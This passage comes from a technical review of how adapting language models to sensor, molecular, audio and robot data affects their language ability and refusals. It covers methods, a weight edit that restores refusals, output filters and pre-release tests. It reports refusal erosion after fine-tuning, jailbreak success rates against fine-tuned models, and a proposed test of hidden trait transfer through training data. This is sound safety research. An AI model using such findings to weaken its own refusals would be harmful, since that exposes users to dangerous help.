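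The part of each example that the model learns to produce also matters. In the number experiments, the student learned to write the teacher's numbers. Tabula-8B learns to produce only the label at the end of each row, and OpenTSLM writes text about a signal without reproducing it, so hidden patterns in their inputs would have much less influence than patterns in their answers. ChatTime does learn to produce series values, and its developers used LoRA at rank 8, as in the Zurich reproduction. It is therefore a reasonable candidate for a test, although its special value tokens may not share the accidental connections that ordinary digits have.

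Such a test would take few resources. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of one chat model, each on a different dataset of equal length: real heart rates, series generated by a formula, and series written by a copy of the model with a known trait. They would then ask each model the same English questions, once in plain form and once formatted like the training data. If only the third model changed its answers, that would directly support the inference about measured data.

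## What keeps language ability and safety intact during adaptation?

The surest way to keep a language model's abilities is to leave its weights unchanged. Some methods instead limit how much the weights change, and others let every weight change, then repair the damage. Most tests of these methods measured knowledge, and few measured refusals.

### Calling the specialist as a tool

Agentic-Tx, which Wang and colleagues built alongside TxGemma, uses Gemini 2.5, an ordinary chat model, without retraining it. Gemini responds to the user and can call 18 tools. Six of them run TxGemma. One of these sends questions to the Chat version, and the other five predict properties such as toxicity or success in a phase 1 trial. The remaining 12 tools search the literature and the web or look up molecules and genes.

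Gemini alternates between reasoning and calling tools. When a request matches a tool, the tool extracts the inputs it needs, runs its own code and returns a structured result, which Gemini uses in its reply. TxGemma-Predict therefore receives only well-formed queries, so it can't answer a user's follow-up question with a stray "(B)". But a well-formed query can still contain an error. If a damaged SMILES string happens to describe a possible molecule, TxGemma will return a prediction for it, and Gemini may repeat that prediction in fluent English.

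The table gives accuracy without and with the tools, in percent:

| General model | Choosing drug candidates (ChemBench) | Chemistry (GPQA) | Chemistry and biology (Humanity's Last Exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.6 → 65.0 | 48.2 → 51.8 | 10.6 → 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 58.4 → 65.5 | 53.3 → 62.4 | 11.1 → 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 → 66.2 | 79.5 → 81.7 | 17.9 → 20.1 |

The tools helped every time, but helped the newest model least on the first test. The GPQA set has only 47 questions, so the 2.2-point gain there is a single question. TxGemma doesn't account for all of the improvement, because on Humanity's Last Exam the system mostly used searches of PubMed and Wikipedia. The typical tool took 0.55 seconds to run and the slowest took 28.2 seconds, with up to eight calls per question.

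*QuAnTS* (2025), a benchmark of questions about recorded human movement, includes a similar system for time series. A separate network labels each part of a recording with one of 19 actions, and an unmodified Llama or Qwen model reads the labels as text. The language model therefore keeps its abilities. The system answers well, but its labelling network needed training labels that the competing systems did not have. The language model can't answer questions about details the labels omit, such as how high someone raised an arm.

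Agentic-Tx uses Gemini without retraining it, so Gemini's tendency to refuse should be unchanged, though Agentic-Tx's published benchmarks do not test this. If Gemini fails to recognise a harmful request, TxGemma-Predict is unlikely to refuse it, because TxGemma-Predict was trained to give an answer for any molecule in the right format.

### Freezing the model and training an encoder

A developer who wants the language model to take in the signal itself can freeze the model and train only an encoder. *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) does this for sound. Its encoder passes information to the language model through the cache, which stores what the attention layers computed for earlier tokens. Performance on text alone stays exactly the same. With small models, the system comes close to a fine-tuned one on audio tasks.

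*Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) makes clear that this guarantee has a limit. The paper adds sound and thermal images to a frozen embedding model, which turns inputs into vectors and can't converse. The model's behaviour is unchanged only for inputs without sound or thermal images. When a sound clip is present, the added components also affect how the model processes the accompanying text. By the same logic, a frozen model with a sensor encoder should respond to a harmful request typed on its own just as its source model does, but it may respond differently when the request comes with a heart recording.

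There is some evidence that freezing the language model protects refusals. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) intervened on different parts of audio models and measured how this changed their preference for starting a reply with a refusal. Interventions on the middle-to-late layers of the inherited language model, which freezing leaves unchanged, had the largest effect. Those on the tested parts of the connection to the audio encoder had almost no effect. The paper cautions that these results do not show where the model computes refusal or that the audio pathway is irrelevant.

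Freezing the source model can greatly reduce performance on the new task. In *UAM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built robot models from Qwen2.5-7B and PaliGemma, with the source model either frozen or trainable. The frozen versions kept their question-answering scores but predicted robot actions much less accurately. The effect is harder to judge for time series because, according to *Chronicle* (2026), no earlier model that combined text and time series had been tested against both dedicated forecasters and dedicated language models on those models' own benchmarks.

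### LoRA and penalties on weight changes

LoRA's record is very uneven. *QuAnTS* also reports fine-tuning a language model on movement recordings written out as text, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at reduced precision. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by seven orders of magnitude. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts N tokens of text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens))

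A ten-million-fold increase means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of ten million. The model's answers about movement showed little sign of this drop. All its replies to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions were valid, and its open answers scored 0.88, compared with 0.07 for ChatTS.

Unfamiliar numbers can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity also rose drastically in a version trained on the questions without the recordings. The narrow range of questions and answers or the training settings may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the increase undermines ProLLaMA's claim that LoRA by itself prevents catastrophic forgetting. LoRA doesn't reliably protect refusals either, since Roh and colleagues used LoRA in the audio experiments that weakened refusals.

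Another option is to let every weight change but penalise changes to the weights that matter most for language. Sharma and colleagues tried this when they taught BERT arithmetic, by adding this term to the training loss:

penalty = λ · Σᵢ ½ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on ordinary text are to that weight. They compared the result with GenBERT, an earlier model whose developers had used replay:

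| Model | Replayed text samples | Grammaticality | Inference between sentences | Sums in the trained range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | – | 0.59 | 83.9% | – |
| Arithmetic without protection | 0 | 0.08 | 32.7% | 96.6% |
| GenBERT, with replay | 1 million | 0.54 | 83.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic with the penalty | 0 | 0.58 | 84.1% | 98.0% |

The penalty worked about as well as a million replayed samples and did not reduce accuracy on the sums. But BERT is tiny by current standards and can't hold a conversation, so the experiment provides no evidence about refusals. The method also stores two extra numbers for every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of weights.

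Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard follows a related principle. It is designed to keep the internal structure behind refusal stable while a text model learns a new task, so that less needs repair later.

### Replaying general text and instructions

TxGemma-Chat is the clearest case for replay. It kept nearly all of its source model's MMLU score, though it predicted less accurately than TxGemma-Predict. The timing of replay also matters, since replay during TimeBraid's first training stage made almost no difference to its final score.

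Mixing general data into training does not guarantee that a robot model keeps its language ability. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained this way in *Actions as Language*. MolmoAct scored 57.5 on reading text in pictures but only 2.0 on questions about diagrams, while π0.5 scored 10.0 on the first test and 27.0 on the second. MolmoAct's 2.0 is well below what random guessing would score on a multiple-choice test, so most of its replies to the diagram questions were probably unusable.

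None of these projects published a refusal rate. Replay probably helps most with the abilities covered by the replayed data, so a developer who wants a model to keep refusing harmful requests should include examples of such requests with good refusals. Robot models declined hazardous tasks only after training on examples in which the refusals were expressed as movements.

### Rewriting the new data as language

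Hancock and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by making the new data look more familiar. Many robot models represent movements with the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. Their model, VLM2VLA, writes movements as ordinary text in three steps: a subtask, a rough plan such as "move left", and a list of numbers. In the list, [−0.002, −0.004, −0.023, 1.0] means a small movement along three axes, mostly downwards, with the gripper open. The model's probability for the whole output is

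p(l, m, a | o, L) = p(l | o, L) · p(m | l, o) · p(a | m, l, o)

where o is the camera image, L the instruction, l the subtask, m the plan and a the list of movements. Gemini converted existing robot recordings into this form for about $900, and the researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on them with LoRA.

Before fine-tuning, Gemma assigned much higher probabilities to actions written as ordinary text than to the same actions written with unlikely tokens. This fits the idea that familiar data require smaller changes to the model, but the result was almost guaranteed because the tokens were chosen for being unlikely.

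The more informative comparison is between VLM2VLA and a second model that Hancock and colleagues trained in the same way, except that they replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten unlikely tokens. On 12 benchmarks of questions about images, VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of its source model's score on every one and about 96% on average. The second model kept about 91% on average and beat VLM2VLA on five of the 12. Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA was mainly responsible for preventing forgetting. However, the second model still wrote its subtasks and plans in English, so the comparison tested the effect of replacing the digits, not of removing language altogether.

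Ordinary text made more difference to what the robot could do. In more than 800 trials with a real robot arm, OpenVLA was best at simple, familiar tasks and VLM2VLA was competitive, but VLM2VLA did much better when the instructions were in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. Hancock reports in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control* that when the models were told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, the version with unlikely tokens succeeded in 30%, and the other models scored near zero.

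VLM2VLA is slow, typically taking 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements. It can't rotate the gripper, and it relies on a separate Gemini model to detect when each subtask is finished. Writing data as text can take far more computing resources when the signals are dense, as OpenTSLM's sleep-staging test showed.

The project's website, *Action as Language*, says that the preserved knowledge lets the model reason about safety risks. The experiments do not measure whether the model refuses harmful tasks.

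### Giving the new skill its own pathway

Zhang and colleagues argue that robot models forget because one network has to recognise objects and also supply the details needed for movement. UAM, which they released in May 2026, divides this work among three networks that exchange information through attention. The first is BAGEL, a model that can both interpret and generate images. The second also starts from BAGEL but learns to predict how the scene will change, and the third produces the movements. Training minimises

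L = L(movements) + λ · L(predicted image)

Training can change every weight, and the training data contain no general questions about images. If the second network supplies the details needed for movement, training should change the first network less.

UAM lost less than 5% of BAGEL's question-answering ability on average. Scores fell from 55.3 to 53.7 on MMMU and from 73.1 to 68.2 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. UAM also had the highest average success on unfamiliar robot tasks of the versions compared.

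It is less certain that the second network prevented the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues compared several designs on robot tasks but ran the full set of question-answering tests only on the best-performing one, so there is no comparable score for BAGEL trained without the extra network. UAM was also trained on only about 3,000 demonstrations, which may have limited the forgetting. TimeBraid has a similar separation, but its language model still lost general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra network makes the model more complex to train and use, and they did not test refusals.

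### Repairing the model afterwards

If the damage is already done, a developer who still has the source model can merge the two. Like DG-Hard, the method in *Bring Back Language to Actions* splits the weight update into simple patterns, but it learns how much of each one to keep:

W(merged) = W(source) + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ

Here σₖ is the pattern's strength, and uₖ and vₖ describe its shape. Each αₖ lies between 0, which removes the pattern, and 1, which keeps it in full. The method sets the αₖ values by training on image captions and robot movements together, while both sets of original weights stay fixed.

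For π0.5, merging raised accuracy on a test of questions about images from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to the source model's 53.8%. Success on three sets of simulated robot tasks changed by less than 3 points. π0-FAST recovered less, reaching 28.9%, and lost 8 to 9 points on the robot tasks. Simply averaging the old and new weights, which had worked fairly well for text models, reduced success on the robot tasks to zero. The experiments were all in simulation and did not test refusals.

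A method called SPECTRA restores refusals directly. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from the source model and use it to edit weights in the fine-tuned one:

W′ = W + α · r rᵀ Π W

The edit adds α(rᵀΠh) · r to a layer's output h, where r is the refusal direction, α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of h that is most active on harmful requests. The push along the refusal direction should therefore be strong for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones. The edit needs no further training, though the researchers adjusted the settings for each model.

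They tested versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit, and the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless instructions:

| Model and domain | General harmful requests | Harmful requests from the domain | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
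| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

The Llama models already refused all the general requests, so the edit could restore refusals to these requests only in Gemma. The edit helped less against prompts optimised to break the model. One such attack still succeeded 47% of the time against the financial Llama model, down from 62%. Scores on specialist domain knowledge changed by about 3 points at most. The largest loss on general tests was 5 points, for the financial Gemma model.

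These domains are all text, so using SPECTRA on a sensor or protein model would be an extrapolation. SPECTRA also needs a source model that refuses, so it can't directly repair Tabula-8B or ChatTime. Π comes from harmful requests written in words, so the edit might not work when the harmful content is a molecule or a signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that another repair brought fine-tuned text models close to their original level of safety.

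### How the methods compare

| Method | Example | Language ability kept | Cost | Refusal results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist as a tool | Agentic-Tx | All | Extra calls; the general model sees only the specialist's results | None |
| Frozen model with an encoder | *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* | All, for text alone | Small for audio, large for robot control | Indirect evidence from audio models |
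| LoRA | *QuAnTS*; VLM2VLA | From almost none to about 96% | Often less accurate than full fine-tuning | Weakened in audio models |
| Penalty on weight changes | Sharma and colleagues | Nearly all, in BERT | Extra memory | None |
| Replay | TxGemma-Chat | Nearly all | About 11% on the new tasks | None published |
| Data rewritten as language | VLM2VLA | About 96%, together with LoRA | Slow output | None |
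| Separate pathway | UAM | More than 95% | A larger, more complex system | None |
| Merging with the source | *Bring Back Language to Actions* | Most for π0.5, about half for π0-FAST | Up to 9 points of robot success | None |
| Refusal edit | Chhabra and colleagues | Nearly all that remained after fine-tuning | Up to 5 points on general tests | Improved in text models |

The percentages come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. For a developer who can run two models, the safest starting point is to have the general model call the specialist as a tool, because this doesn't change the general model's knowledge or refusals. This works poorly when the answer depends on details of the signal that the specialist doesn't report.

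### What can a filter judge?

A filter is separate software that checks a model's input or output. It can block a harmful request even when the model itself, such as Time-LLM, cannot refuse. An input filter can check the user's words, but text filters for robots missed most requests whose harm was only implied. An input filter can also reject invalid data, but checking whether data is valid doesn't reveal what the user intends.

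Filtering outputs is harder when they aren't text. A forecast of 400 megawatts looks the same whether or not the request was sensible, so a filter can check only whether the number is plausible. To screen a new molecule or protein, a filter would have to predict its effects. A toxicity predictor might flag some dangerous molecules, but it would also flag legitimate drug candidates, and some of its predictions would be wrong.

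A filter needs a view of the scene to judge a robot's movements. VLM2VLA's separate Gemini model is already shown the scene after each set of movements, but it checks only for progress, not for danger. A similar checker in HazardArena missed every property hazard. The filter should receive the request, the data and the output together, because an output that is harmless in one context can be dangerous in another.

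### Tests to run before release

Developers should run these tests on the source model as well as the adapted one, and repeat them after any repair:

1. General knowledge: run MMLU and score both the answer probabilities and the written answers. TimeBraid lost 9.6 points, and OpenVLA scored zero on tests that required written answers.
2. Instruction following: run IFEval. Mistral lost more than 20 points after training on tables, while its MMLU score barely moved.
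3. Refusal: use general harmful requests, harmful requests from the model's own field and harmless requests, with and without a signal attached, in every output format. The financial Gemma model answered 21% of general harmful requests but 72% of financial ones, and vision-language models refused far less often when they had to mark an image than when they answered in words.
4. Abstention: remove or shuffle the signal, mix in questions that the data can answer, and penalise wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. ChatTS kept giving numbers without its statistics program, and only 1% of them were close to correct.
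5. Out-of-format input: ask ordinary follow-up questions, both at the start of a conversation and after a prompt in the trained format, and submit some invalid data. TxGemma-Predict answered "(B)" to an open question, and sample code for ESM-2 returned a class for a sentence about a dog.
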